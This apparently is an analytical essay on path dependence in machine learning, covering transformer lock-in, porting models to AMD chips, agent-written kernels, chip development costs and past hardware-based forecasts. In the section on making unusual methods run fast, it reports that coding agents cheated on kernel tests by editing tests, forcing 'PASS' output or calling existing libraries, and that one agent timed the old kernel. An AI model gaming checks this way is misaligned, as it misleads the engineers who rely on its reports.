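Tuning is one of several sources of increasing returns in machine learning. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues observe in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that once a class of models gets recognition, researchers adapt it to more tasks and find better settings, which improves its results and leaves neglected methods further behind.

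Software is another source of path dependence. Engineers write fast kernels first for the methods that many people use, and those kernels bring in more users. Mince, Dinh and colleagues note in *The Grand Illusion* (2023) that kernels are often heavily optimised for one type of chip. They found that 92% of the functions they tested in JAX, a framework that Google designed with its TPUs in mind, ran faster on a TPU than on a GPU. But the most-used functions in the frameworks they tested failed on unfamiliar chips about as often as rarely used ones, so popularity doesn't guarantee support everywhere.

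The other sources of path dependence are staff, chips and trained weights. Engineers who have spent years training transformers know how to fix problems with them, much as typists knew QWERTY. Large chip orders pay for the next generation of similar chips. A company with a trained transformer can adapt its weights to a new product at a small fraction of the original cost, but it may have to train a very different architecture from random weights.

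All these advantages have limits. Better kernels can speed up a method that already runs at 40% utilisation by at most a factor of 2.5. A company can use an old model's output as training text for a new architecture. Experienced staff can learn new methods, although the company loses some time while they do.

The most important limit may be that rival methods share most of their tools. Suppose each user of A adds 0.1 to A's value and 0.08 to B's, because both run on the same chips and use many of the same kernels. A lead of 21 users then gives A an advantage of only 0.42. Lock-in requires a lead of 101, which takes an average of 10,201 choices instead of 441. This reasonably describes the competition between transformers and Mamba.

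Machine learning also has a few very large adopters, unlike Arthur's market of many small ones. If one of them switched to a new method, that decision alone could give the method a large lead. The company could also write its own kernels, so it wouldn't have to wait for others to make the method practical.

Early leads can come from events unrelated to hardware. Dehghani and colleagues compared about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks. Depending on which four tasks they counted, any of six models could come first. This shows how easily the choice of test can affect which idea gets attention next. The models were mostly variants of the transformer, though, so the result doesn't show that a benchmark could have put a different family first.

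Nobody can measure the transformer's lead in the units of Arthur's model, but the clearest sign of lock-in in that model is that newcomers choose against their own preference. Extropic's move towards transformer-like models looks like an example, because the company was founded to offer an alternative. But Alibaba and Moonshot have replaced about three-quarters of the attention layers in some of their models with recurrent ones. The field seems to be locked in to large networks built from matrix multiplications, but not to attention in every layer.

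### Has AI research narrowed?

If researchers are locked into one approach, their work should become less varied. In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos studied AI preprints and found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less diverse than purely academic research and focused more on deep learning. Companies also had more influence on other researchers' work, which could spread this narrower focus.

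Later measurements conflict. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted AI papers into 150 topics and suggests that deep learning may be overshadowing the others, consistent with earlier evidence of narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much the vocabulary of scientific papers overlaps. Vocabulary diversity fell almost linearly in computer science but stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It also seemed to fall in the health and life sciences, but much of that decline disappeared after the researchers removed 105 standard phrases, so such measurements need careful checking. The computer science result also covers the whole field, which could become less diverse simply because more of its researchers now work on AI.

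*Paper Espresso* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about AI. It counted up to 408 new topics a month, and the entropy of the topics, a measure of how evenly papers are spread across them, stayed at about 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. But many topics can share one method. Robots and proteins count as different topics even if papers on both use a transformer. In the same data, papers about diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps, moved from an older convolutional design to the transformer.

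Variety of topics matters less to a forecaster than variety of methods, which these studies measure only indirectly. Less variety of methods wouldn't prove lock-in, because researchers would also converge on a method that was simply better.

### Smooth progress from an unpredictable method

Overall performance may be predictable even if nobody can predict which method will win. In the worked example, the winning technology is worth an average of 109 to newcomers once it has 1,000 users, whether it is A or B.

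This works only if the competing methods improve at similar rates. If each user added 0.2 to B's value but only 0.1 to A's, then after 1,000 users B would be worth 209 and A only 109. The early events that determined the winner would then also determine how fast the field progressed.

Comparisons of LSTMs and transformers give conflicting evidence on how much it mattered which architecture the field adopted. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a field stuck with the LSTM they tested would have fallen further behind every year. If researchers had first developed the modernised recurrent networks of Danieli and colleagues, performance today might be fairly similar to what it is now. The second comparison is probably a better guide, because researchers who stayed with recurrent networks would have kept improving them.

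Lock-in can also make a trend look more reliable than it is. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how, for about a decade, statistical translation systems built on tables of phrases improved by a roughly constant amount each time developers doubled the training text. Neural networks then abruptly replaced these systems. Someone who extended the trend in 2012 would have correctly described how the old method responded to more data but missed the change of method.

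The old method improved by the same amount each time its text doubled, so each improvement took twice as much text as the last. This also made the method easier to displace. A forecaster could have seen the growing need for text without knowing what would come next. Saphra and colleagues say that new approaches based on newer hardware made the switch possible, and they advise researchers to keep exploring methods that might scale well on future chips.

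Overall performance is also harder to forecast without knowing which method will win when many areas depend on the same one. Suppose that performance in each of ten areas is equally likely to grow by 20% or 40% a year, depending on which method wins there. If the areas choose independently, average growth will usually be within about 3 percentage points of 30%. If all ten use the same method, it will be either 20% or 40%. When researchers in vision, language and biology all adopt the transformer, any limit or breakthrough that affects it affects all three fields, so overall progress depends more on a single choice that is hard to predict.

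## What it costs to leave the established path

Lock-in lasts only while the expense and effort of switching outweigh the benefits. In machine learning, how hard it is to switch depends on what someone wants to change. A company may want to run a familiar model on another maker's chip, a researcher may want an unusual method to run fast on an ordinary GPU, and some methods may need a new kind of chip. AI agents that write code have made it much easier to change chip suppliers. They have helped less with making unusual methods run fast, and developing a new chip still takes years.

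### Moving a known method to another chip

In 2023 Mince and colleagues tried to measure how easily programs move between chips by testing PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three frameworks meant to run on both GPUs and TPUs. They ranked each framework's functions by how often they appear in public code, then took the 20 most used and five at random from each tenth of the ranking. After replacing or dropping functions that had no suitable test, they had 63 to 65 per framework. They ran the frameworks' own tests, mostly on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

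The table separates functions that would not run at all from those that passed only some of their tests.

| Framework | GPU: failed partly | GPU: failed completely | TPU: failed partly | TPU: failed completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 8% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| PyTorch | 3% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| JAX | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

On the TPU, 28 of the 63 PyTorch functions (44%) failed wholly or partly. Real programs use many functions, and if failures were independent, a program with ten randomly chosen PyTorch functions would have had about a 15% chance of containing none that failed completely. The most common reason for failure across the frameworks was that nobody had written the necessary kernel. Failure rates on the A100 GPU were almost the same as on the older T4.

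Many of the functions that did run were very slow. All 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both chips were slower on the TPU, and 35 were more than ten times slower. An ordinary convolution took only 1.5 times as long, but one sorting function took about 6,000 times as long. These figures probably overstate the slowdown in a real training run. The tests were tiny, so compiling a program or moving data to the chip made up a large share of the measured time. A program that repeats the same operations for weeks would do some of that work only once.

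Two years later, AMD's GPUs gave a clearer example of how much poor software can reduce performance, because they closely resemble NVIDIA's. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford project, compared AMD's MI355X with NVIDIA's B200. The MI355X does 2,500 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second and the B200 2,200 trillion, and both move 8 trillion bytes per second. The MI355X therefore needs about 313 FLOPs per byte to reach full speed and the B200 about 275, so under the roofline model the same methods should suit both. But for one step in training a Llama-style transformer, two of the standard AMD kernels ran at only 30% and 24% of the best speed achieved on the same chip.

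Experts wrote AMD's fastest kernels by hand in assembly, choosing the chip's individual instructions. Compilers could generate kernels from simpler code, but these kernels were too slow. The Triton compiler, for example, had trouble tracking which values still needed a place in the chip's registers, the small storage slots that feed the arithmetic units. AMD had also left some details of the chip's memory undocumented. Writing assembly by hand takes too long to do for every operation, so many widely used operations ran badly or not at all. NVIDIA's chips had once been hard to program too. Engineers took two years after the H100's release to publish open-source attention kernels that ran at its peak speed.

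Hu and colleagues replaced the assembly with a small library. Programmers write operations on whole tiles, which are blocks of a matrix, and the library handles how the chip stores and moves them. Their attention kernel took about 500 lines and on average beat AMD's own kernels, including the assembly versions. The tile operations were much the same as on NVIDIA's chips, but the memory layout and scheduling had to differ. Programmers can reuse a kernel's general structure, but they still have to redo the details for each chip.

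### What Claude moved to AMD's chips

In July 2026 Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, told AMD's annual conference that Anthropic's AI model Claude had done this kind of work over a weekend, when the team had expected a big project. 李 reports in *一周末打通AMD全套适配* that one engineer set Claude to work on a single rack supplied by AMD, and by Monday had a chart showing one of Anthropic's leading models running steadily faster.

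Anthropic made a more specific claim in November, on a slide shown to investors before its stock market listing. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview got one model's prompt processing running on the MI355X in about three days, compared with up to 12 months before. Claude wrote almost all the kernels on its own. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) adds that the model was an internal one and that the result reached a usable level of performance. IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026) reports that the slide presented GPUs as increasingly interchangeable.

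The three-day figure covers only prompt processing for one finished model. This stage suits accelerators best because the chip handles many tokens together. The figure doesn't cover writing the answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth, or training, which needs the kernels that Hu and colleagues found to be very slow on AMD's chips. A usable speed may still be well below what the chip can do.

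Claude's advantage over a well-prepared team seems to have been much smaller than the roughly 120-fold drop from 12 months to three days. Twelve months is the top of a range, and skilled teams could already work much faster. Modular, which sells software designed to run on many chips, described a 14-day move to the same AMD chip in October 2025 (Modular, 2025). Its program ran immediately, and the engineers then worked on making it faster. The comparison is rough because the two jobs were different.

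Both companies also benefit from the claim. Anthropic sells Claude as a programmer and was about to sell shares, while AMD wants customers to believe that NVIDIA's lead in software no longer matters. AMD says Anthropic will install up to 2 gigawatts of its next generation of chips, and The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and deploying 2 gigawatts* reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The order is some evidence that Anthropic believes its own claim, since a company that expected a year of extra work on every model would be unlikely to place it, but AMD's investment weakens that evidence.

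### After the first port

Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, give a more independent account. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AMD's chips every day and once gave the company no chance of catching NVIDIA. They report that a team of "2.5 engineers" there used coding agents to help get new models running on AMD's chips on the day of release, which would have been impossible three to six months earlier. They also found that the software still had room for large gains. One model responded up to 18 times as fast on AMD's chips after less than 30 days of fixes.

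The harder problems now come after the first port. A fault in one of AMD's kernels made DeepSeek-R1 write fluent but wrong answers, and its score on a school mathematics test fell to zero. AMD fixed that fault in June 2026. A milder one remained in July, when the model scored about 80% with 64 simultaneous requests and about 94% at every other number tested. Techniques that work separately also often fail when engineers combine them across many servers.

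Agents have worsened the shortage of chips for developing software, because each agent needs chips to test its code on and one engineer may run dozens of agents. Shan and colleagues say that AMD has less than a tenth of NVIDIA's stable capacity for developing software. Developers will also have to repeat some of their work for AMD soon, because its next chip, the MI455X, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, whereas NVIDIA's Rubin uses one very similar to its predecessor's.

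Software that is cheap to port can still be expensive to run. In 2026 tests by SemiAnalysis, AMD's MI355X matched NVIDIA's B200 on one measure of performance per dollar for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, until new work on the open-source program vLLM changed the result in August. For GLM 5.3, NVIDIA's chips were up to five times cheaper per token when each user received 150 tokens a second.

Training at scale probably still takes a large team. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trains models on AMD's GPUs, has 58 authors. Meta uses these GPUs alongside NVIDIA's chips and its own to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier.

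Nearly all of this work moves transformers between chips that are becoming more alike. Shan and colleagues write that AMD's MI455X groups threads in sets of 32, as NVIDIA's chips do, has an almost identical unit for moving data, and can read NVIDIA's 4-bit number format. Making these moves easier weakens NVIDIA's position, but it doesn't help a method that runs badly on both companies' chips.

### Making an unusual method run fast

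A researcher whose method runs slowly on a GPU has to decide whether a faster kernel is worth paying for. If the experiments would cost B dollars in chip time and the kernel would make them s times as fast, then:

saving = B × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose a specialist charges $75,000 for a kernel that makes a program four times as fast. The kernel pays for itself only if the experiments would have cost more than $100,000 without it. If an agent can write the kernel for $3,000, that threshold falls to $4,000, and many more research groups spend that much. These prices are invented, but they illustrate why cheaper programming should help small projects most.

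Agents will also speed up transformers, but a program that runs at 40% utilisation has much less room to improve than one at 2%, which could in principle become 50 times as fast. Equal effort on both should therefore narrow the gap, but companies have little reason to spend equally, because even a tiny speed-up to the transformers they already run saves them a lot of money.

The evidence that agents can do this comes mostly from transformers. AMD's Hyperloom system measures a running model, finds the slowest kernels and has an agent called GEAK rewrite them. It keeps a new kernel only if the whole system runs faster in a side-by-side test. Shan and colleagues report that rewriting one ordinary matrix operation raised a model's overall speed by about 22% on the MI355X. For the grouped multiplications in mixtures of experts, where each expert may receive a different number of tokens, the gains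 stopped at around 10%.

That difference might mean that agents are worse at irregular operations, or just that the existing kernel was already close to the chip's limit. Neither operation is unusual enough to show how agents would do with something like a capsule network. Capsules would be a good test, because in 2019 Barham and Isard described exactly what went wrong with them.

Success on transformers probably carries over to methods built from the same parts. The tile operations in Hu and colleagues' library are general, so an agent could use them for many new layers that multiply matrices. Success is less likely to carry over when the method leaves the chip idle. Danieli and colleagues, for example, had to simplify their recurrent networks before training them in parallel was practical. An agent told to speed up a program without changing its results would not be allowed to make that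 kind of simplification.

Checking the work is also harder for a new method. Shan and colleagues describe agents that cheated on kernel tests by editing the test, making the program print "PASS" regardless of the result, or calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel. At one point, GEAK timed the old kernel instead of the agent's new one. AMD's developers had to add protections against all of these problems.

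When engineers move a transformer to a new chip, they know what scores it should get and can notice if something is wrong. Nobody knows how well a new method should score, so a slightly wrong kernel could make a good method look bad. A researcher can compare the fast kernel with a slow, simple version on small inputs, but that may miss faults that appear only at certain sizes, like the one at 64 requests. Hooker worried that good ideas fail because they run slowly, and careless use of agents could cause others to fail because their fast kernels compute the wrong results.

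A new method is also at a small disadvantage when setting speed targets. Hyperloom takes its targets from SemiAnalysis's published results for competing chips, which don't exist for a new method. The roofline model still gives the agent an upper limit to aim for.

### Building a different chip

Hooker estimated in 2020 that developing a chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. The cost doesn't seem to have fallen since. Etched put it at $50–100 million in 2024. Dean's 2025 figure was about 150 people for 12 to 18 months, or 150–225 person-years. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, that is $45–68 million, which is within Hooker's range.

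A company needs far more money to sell a new chip than the chip project itself costs. Etched's latest funding round alone was 7 to 14 times its estimate for a chip project. Delivering complete systems also takes a long time. AMD presented its Helios rack, which holds 72 MI455X chips, in mid-2025, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic's first gigawatt will ship in the first half of 2027.

AI could reduce the design cost in particular. If the automated design that Dean predicted becomes available, it would save much of the $45–68 million and perhaps a year of waiting. But many of the delays with Helios had other causes. Shan and colleagues say that the chip's signals are too weak for much of the rack's wiring, so each rack needs more than 550 extra chips to restore them. Each of the rack's six switch trays also needs 1,728 internal cables, any of which can fail during assembly. AMD dropped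 a planned second tier of memory, probably because memory was scarce. Better design tools might have prevented the weak signals, but they can't increase the supply of memory or install the cables.

For the largest AI companies, the cost of designing a chip is already minor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a $100 million chip project would cost about 0.01% of that. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, reports that Anthropic is now helping to design its own chip, as Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI already do. The chip is meant to run finished models more cheaply. Such projects reduce a company's dependence on NVIDIA, but they give it little reason to support methods it doesn't already use.

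A company's order for specialised chips can also become a poor fit when its own priorities change, even without a new kind of algorithm. Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's MI455X orders are for a version with half as many computing dies and memory stacks, which Meta's engineers chose for recommending posts and advertisements. They chose it before Meta set up TBD Lab, its group for advanced language models, which has no interest in the smaller chip.

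Large orders make it more expensive to change methods, even when the chips are flexible. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* announced a deal for up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars. Suppose a new method runs badly on the chips a company already owns. If the company buys different chips, it pays their full cost, while the old ones cost only power and upkeep. If power and upkeep are a fifth of the total cost, the new method's full cost has to be less than a fifth of the old method's before it makes sense to switch off the old chips early.

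A fast-growing company can avoid part of this problem by keeping its old chips and buying different ones for the new method. Long contracts make this harder because they commit the company years in advance to many of the chips it will receive. Anthropic orders from several suppliers, which protects it if one of them falls behind. But TPUs and AMD's GPUs are both designed around matrix multiplication, so this variety wouldn't help much if a very different method proved better.

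A supplier may have to offer large discounts to get customers to switch even between similar chips, as AMD has done. Shan and colleagues calculate that Meta and OpenAI could receive AMD stock worth about 105% of what they pay for their Helios racks, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. In Arthur's terms, AMD is paying adopters to choose the technology that is behind. A start-up with an unproven kind of chip could hardly offer as much.

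### The barrier that matters most

The chip is now the main barrier for a method that can't use fast matrix multiplication. Software used to be a barrier for many other methods too, including some that accelerators could have run efficiently. Agents have greatly lowered the software barrier for transformers, and probably for close relatives such as Mamba. For those relatives, the larger barrier is now probably proving that they work at scale, since results from small models can be misleading and only a few companies can afford to train the biggest ones.

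A method that needs its own chip also has to compete with methods that keep improving while the chip is being developed. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for the two years it takes to develop a chip, established methods would become eight times as efficient. A rival that looked eight times as efficient at the start would only match them when its chip arrived, unless its inventors had improved it in the meantime on hardware that ran it badly.

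## How forecasts based on hardware have turned out

Once a method has become dominant, people can usually find a hardware trend that favoured it. An engineer at the AI company MosaicML explained why on the Latent Space podcast in May 2023, saying that popular models always run fast on current chips because nobody would have developed them otherwise. So a dominant method's good fit with hardware is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted its success. Predictions made beforehand are a better test, as long as it is clear whether they were about which method would win, when it would win or how fast AI would improve.

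### Betting on parallel computers

Jeff Dean's 1990 undergraduate thesis was about training neural networks on many processors at once. Dean told Patel that he tried two approaches on a 32-processor machine. In one, every processor held a copy of the whole network and worked on different examples. In the other, each processor held part of the network, and the examples passed from one processor to the next. According to Synced's *Jeff Dean's 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018), the first approach gained more speed as the network and the data grew. Engineers still use both approaches to train large models.

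Dean recalls believing that 32 processors would be enough to train really good networks. It took about a million times more compute, which became available around 2008–2010. The method worked, but nearly 20 years later than he expected, though this is a successful researcher's memory of his expectations 35 years earlier.

If Dean had known how much compute was missing, he could have estimated the date:

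years to wait = log₂(shortfall) × doubling time

A millionfold shortfall is about 20 doublings. Cireşan's group estimated in 2010 that computing power per euro doubled every 1 to 1.5 years, so closing the shortfall would have taken 20 to 30 years. The hardware trend was good enough to predict the date of the change to within about a decade. But nobody could have worked out the size of the shortfall from the hardware alone, because it depended on how large a network had to be to do something useful.

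Witbrock and Zagha (1989) made the same bet in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*. They trained networks on an experimental IBM machine with 566 processors and a peak speed of 11 billion FLOPs per second. Their program processed 900 million connections per second at about six FLOPs each, or roughly half of peak speed. Neural networks therefore already suited this machine well, but it was far too slow. One of the graphics cards in the 2013 Stanford project did about 150 times as much arithmetic per second.

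Japan's Fifth Generation project also relied on parallel computers, but Hooker lists it among the machines built for logic programming. The trend towards parallel hardware therefore can't explain why Dean picked the right method. Dean says he picked neural networks because they could solve tiny problems that no other approach could solve at the time.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that a computer with the brain's processing power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

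He started with the retina, which checks about a million points for edges or movement ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second.

If one 16-bit operation counts as an instruction, NVIDIA's Rubin GPU does 40 times as many instructions per second as Moravec's $1,000 computer, so it would match his forecast of performance per dollar if it sold for $40,000. Data-centre GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the hardware forecast was roughly right. Moravec's computer could also do enough arithmetic to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 1,000 tokens per second, since the model needs about 98 billion FLOPs per token.

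Moravec's forecast of the pace was less accurate than his forecast of the date. He wrote that computing power per dollar was rising a thousandfold per decade and might speed up further. Epoch AI's later figures for accelerators imply that speed rises 20-fold per decade, or 200-fold with the gain from 16-bit numbers and matrix units. These figures are per chip rather than per dollar. The date was accurate partly because it covered a whole decade and partly because 16-bit operations are an easy standard to meet.

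The estimate of the brain's computing power is also much less certain than the match suggests. In the 1970s Moravec put it at about a trillion operations per second, according to his 2004 account, *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The 1998 figure was a hundred times higher. If computing power doubles every one to two years, that revision alone makes the predicted date 7 to 13 years later. Moravec checked the estimate against IBM's Deep Blue, which matched the world chess champion with about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated computing power. But a modern chess program could have played at that level on an ordinary processor from 1994, so how much compute a task needs depends heavily on the algorithm.

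An earlier forecast by Moravec had failed. In 1978 he argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that computers were about a million times too weak, that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that machines might equal humans by the next decade. Transistors were becoming a hundred times cheaper every decade, but the computers AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions per second until around 1990. Forecasts based on chip progress may therefore be badly wrong about how much computing power researchers can afford.

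In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anyone. Moravec thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to creating one artificial human when real ones were so cheap. Companies now spend far more than that to train a single model, because they can copy it as often as they like.

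Moravec foresaw that what one computer learned would be copied to others. He expected big computers "at the factory" to learn from large data sets and pass the results on to robots with perhaps a thousandth of their power. He also predicted that learning would become more important as computers grew. His evidence was software for reading printed text, which relied on hand-built rules when computers ran at 10 million instructions per second and learned from examples once they passed 100 million. He forecast the general kind of method well, but his prediction would also have fitted many learning methods other than deep networks.

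One of the hardware trends Moravec described no longer holds. He observed that computers had always come with about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. NVIDIA's planned Rubin Ultra has 100,000 times less fast memory than that ratio implies, if each 4-bit operation counts as an instruction. Someone who assumed in 1998 that the ratio would hold might well have expected AI to rely on huge stored tables, as in the world of cheap memory that Dean described to Patel.

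### Graphics chips and sparse networks

In 2005, seven years before AlexNet, Steinkraus and colleagues chose to program neural networks rather than support vector machines on their graphics card. Neural networks did later become dominant, but GPUs turned out to help both methods by a fairly similar amount. The researchers also weren't predicting which method the field would adopt.

In 2020, Hooker made a forecast about how chips would handle two ways of compressing a neural network. Unstructured pruning sets unimportant weights to zero wherever they occur, and weight-specific quantisation stores different weights with different numbers of bits. Chips handled both badly, but Hooker called it "a reasonable prediction" that the next few generations of chips or specialised kernels would fix this. Hooker reasoned that designers would see both methods as safe investments because researchers widely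 agreed that they were useful.

NVIDIA's A100, released the same year, supported only a restricted kind of pruning called 2:4 sparsity. At least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, which lets the chip skip them and multiply up to twice as fast. If a program removed the least useful half of a network's weights, and their positions were effectively random, nearly a third of the groups of four would have too few zeros. The program would then have to remove some of the more useful weights to fit the pattern.

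This kind of sparsity saves less memory than arithmetic. For each group, the chip stores two weights, each with a 2-bit position. With 16-bit weights, that takes 36 bits instead of 64, which could make a memory-bound program 1.8 times as fast. With 4-bit weights, it takes 12 bits instead of 16, which could make the program only 1.3 times as fast. The move to low precision has therefore made this kind of sparsity less valuable.

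Three years after Hooker's forecast, chips that could speed up unstructured sparsity were still rare. The MosaicML engineer said Cerebras was the one exception, because it had designed its chip for sparsity from the beginning and had shown that it could train sparse networks. Jonathan Frankle, MosaicML's chief scientist, was known for his research on pruning but no longer worked on it. He told Latent Space that each bit of structure imposed on where the zeros could go greatly reduced a model's quality, and that his company would probably be using unstructured sparsity if a chip made it easy.

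The memory needed to record positions helps explain why chipmakers were slow. If each remaining 16-bit weight also needs a 16-bit position, a network with half its weights removed uses as much memory as before. With 90% removed, it uses a fifth as much, but the chip still has to fetch numbers from irregular locations in memory. Designers of language models found an easier way to skip weights with mixtures of experts, which leave out whole matrices at a time.

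Hooker's forecast for quantisation turned out better, at least in part. Low precision has become common, and Dean told Patel that people were using 4-bit numbers and some were trying one or two bits. But the formats usually treat weights in groups rather than individually. Recording a separate width for every weight might take 2 bits each, which adds 50% to a 4-bit weight, while an 8-bit scaling factor shared by 32 weights adds about 6%. Even where a model mixes two widths, chips may not take full advantage of this, as DeepSeek found with its 4-bit weights.

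Even when researchers agree that a technique is useful, chips will support it only if its computations are regular enough to run efficiently.

### The wager over the transformer

Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech, that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most natural language processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

Rush explained his side of the bet in an interview with Potts (2022, *Podcast episode*). He was interested in S4, a state-space model that resembles a recurrent network, and was optimistic that someone in a small laboratory could invent something radically new. The abstract of his later talk, *Do we need Attention?* (MLSys), calls the bet "off-hand".

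By October 2022, Rush already expected to lose. He reasoned that companies training very large models had to plan years ahead, so they would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also described a loop in which chipmakers build support for transformers into their hardware, which makes transformers more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. The second reason is a forecast based on hardware, but expecting companies to be cautious leads to the same prediction. Rush's hardware explanation for why transformers lasted would be right only if chips had held the alternatives back, and NVIDIA's newer circuits also speed up rivals such as Mamba.

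Frankle argued from history, telling Latent Space that recurrent networks had lasted for decades, that convolutional networks were still in use, and that fundamental improvements in architecture were rare. The LSTM dates from 1997 and the transformer from 2017. If a dominant design lasts 20 years on average and is equally likely to be replaced at any time, the transformer had about an 81% chance of remaining dominant from October 2022 to the end of the bet. That average is weak because it rests on one example, but the calculation uses no information about chips.

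Forecasters have become more confident in Frankle's side, though Metaculus and Manifold disagree about how likely he is to be right. will_aldred and elifland posted the question on Metaculus in May 2024 as *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. Manifold's play-money market is titled *Is attention all you need?*

| Date | Site | Chance that Frankle wins |
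|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | 90% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% |

Only 19 people had forecast on Metaculus by November 2025, so neither site is very reliable. Different ideas of what counts as transformer-like could explain the whole gap. Suppose everyone gave a 50% chance to an ordinary transformer leading, 48% to a hybrid with both attention and recurrent layers, and 2% to something else. Forecasters who were sure that hybrids count as transformer-like would say 98%, while those who gave hybrids a 30% chance of counting would say 64%.

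The terms leave much room for such disagreement. One Manifold trader reported that Rush said mixtures of experts count if the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids. Rush was unsure about diffusion models built from transformer blocks and told Potts he would have to discuss them with Frankle. Other forecasters have used different rules. Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, which resolved "no" at the end of 2024, required the new method to contain no attention layers. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) accepted anything derived from the transformer, and forecasters put the chance at 94% a month before the question closed in December 2025.

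Even a single layer can be hard to classify. In the simplest form of linear attention, each position t has three vectors: a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The output is a sum over the positions up to t:

y_t = Σ (q_t · k_s) v_s, for s = 1 to t

A program can get the same result by updating a matrix S, which starts at zero:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, and y_t = S_t q_t

The first version looks like attention without the usual normalisation, and the second is a recurrent network. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* argues that the newer recurrent models are much more similar to each other than to ordinary attention, which is a reason to put them in a separate family. A hybrid such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a transformer if the definition requires only some attention, but not if it requires attention in most layers.

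With less than a month left, Frankle looks very likely to win under any broad definition. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the alternatives and found that transformers had dominated language modelling for seven years. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that the survey found no non-transformer among the top ten models on major benchmarks. A strict definition could be harder to apply because the companies with the strongest models generally don't publish their designs.

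### The turn to reasoning models

One Manifold trader sold a position against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The wager is only about architecture, so its outcome could not reflect this shift, which may have mattered more for AI progress.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka calls DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 a very big deal because it showed that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of reasoning. DeepSeek has the model write several answers to the same question, then reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

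Over the long run, chips' speed at arithmetic had grown more than their speed at moving data. This made them more efficient at reading text than at writing it, because a chip writing for one user has to load the model's weights again for every token. A forecaster who looked only at arithmetic intensity would probably have expected developers to avoid long reasoning outputs.

That forecaster would have overlooked how much of the work can run in parallel. If a developer trains a dense model on 32 questions and samples 16 answers to each, the chip can process 512 sequences at once. It then does about 512 FLOPs per byte of weights loaded, well above the 208 that a Rubin needs. Reinforcement learning therefore fits the chips fairly well as long as there are many answers to generate at once.

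The falling price of compute was a better guide. Long reasoning uses more compute on each question, so it is the kind of method Sutton favoured in his 2019 essay. But compute had been getting cheaper for years, so this trend would not have led anyone to expect the change in late 2024.

Chipmakers were also spending more on memory before they could have responded to o1. Memory's share of the cost of AI chips rose during 2024 and 2025, partly because of higher prices, but most chips sold in those years were designed before the reasoning models came out. A forecaster who noticed this in 2024 could have predicted that generating text would become cheaper, though not that developers would use reinforcement learning to train models to generate much more of it.

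The clearest response from chipmakers, NVIDIA's licence for Groq's inference chips, came 15 months after o1. This case fits the view that methods come first better than the view that chips shape them, although chips with more memory were already on the way.

### A procedure for forecasting

These cases are too few to give a success rate, and people tend to remember the forecasts that came true. Still, the cases suggest how to use hardware in a forecast. Suppose we want to predict which kind of design the leading language model will use at the end of 2028. Engineers have already begun designing nearly all the chips that will be running by then.

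To avoid the problem with the wager, the forecaster should first define each type of model. Here, a model is a hybrid if it has any recurrent layers alongside attention, and a transformer if all its sequence layers use attention.

The next step is to list what the planned chips will do efficiently. They multiply large matrices very fast, especially with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and read memory well in long blocks. They do badly with scattered reads and with zeros in arbitrary places, and sequential work uses their full capacity only when they can process many sequences together.

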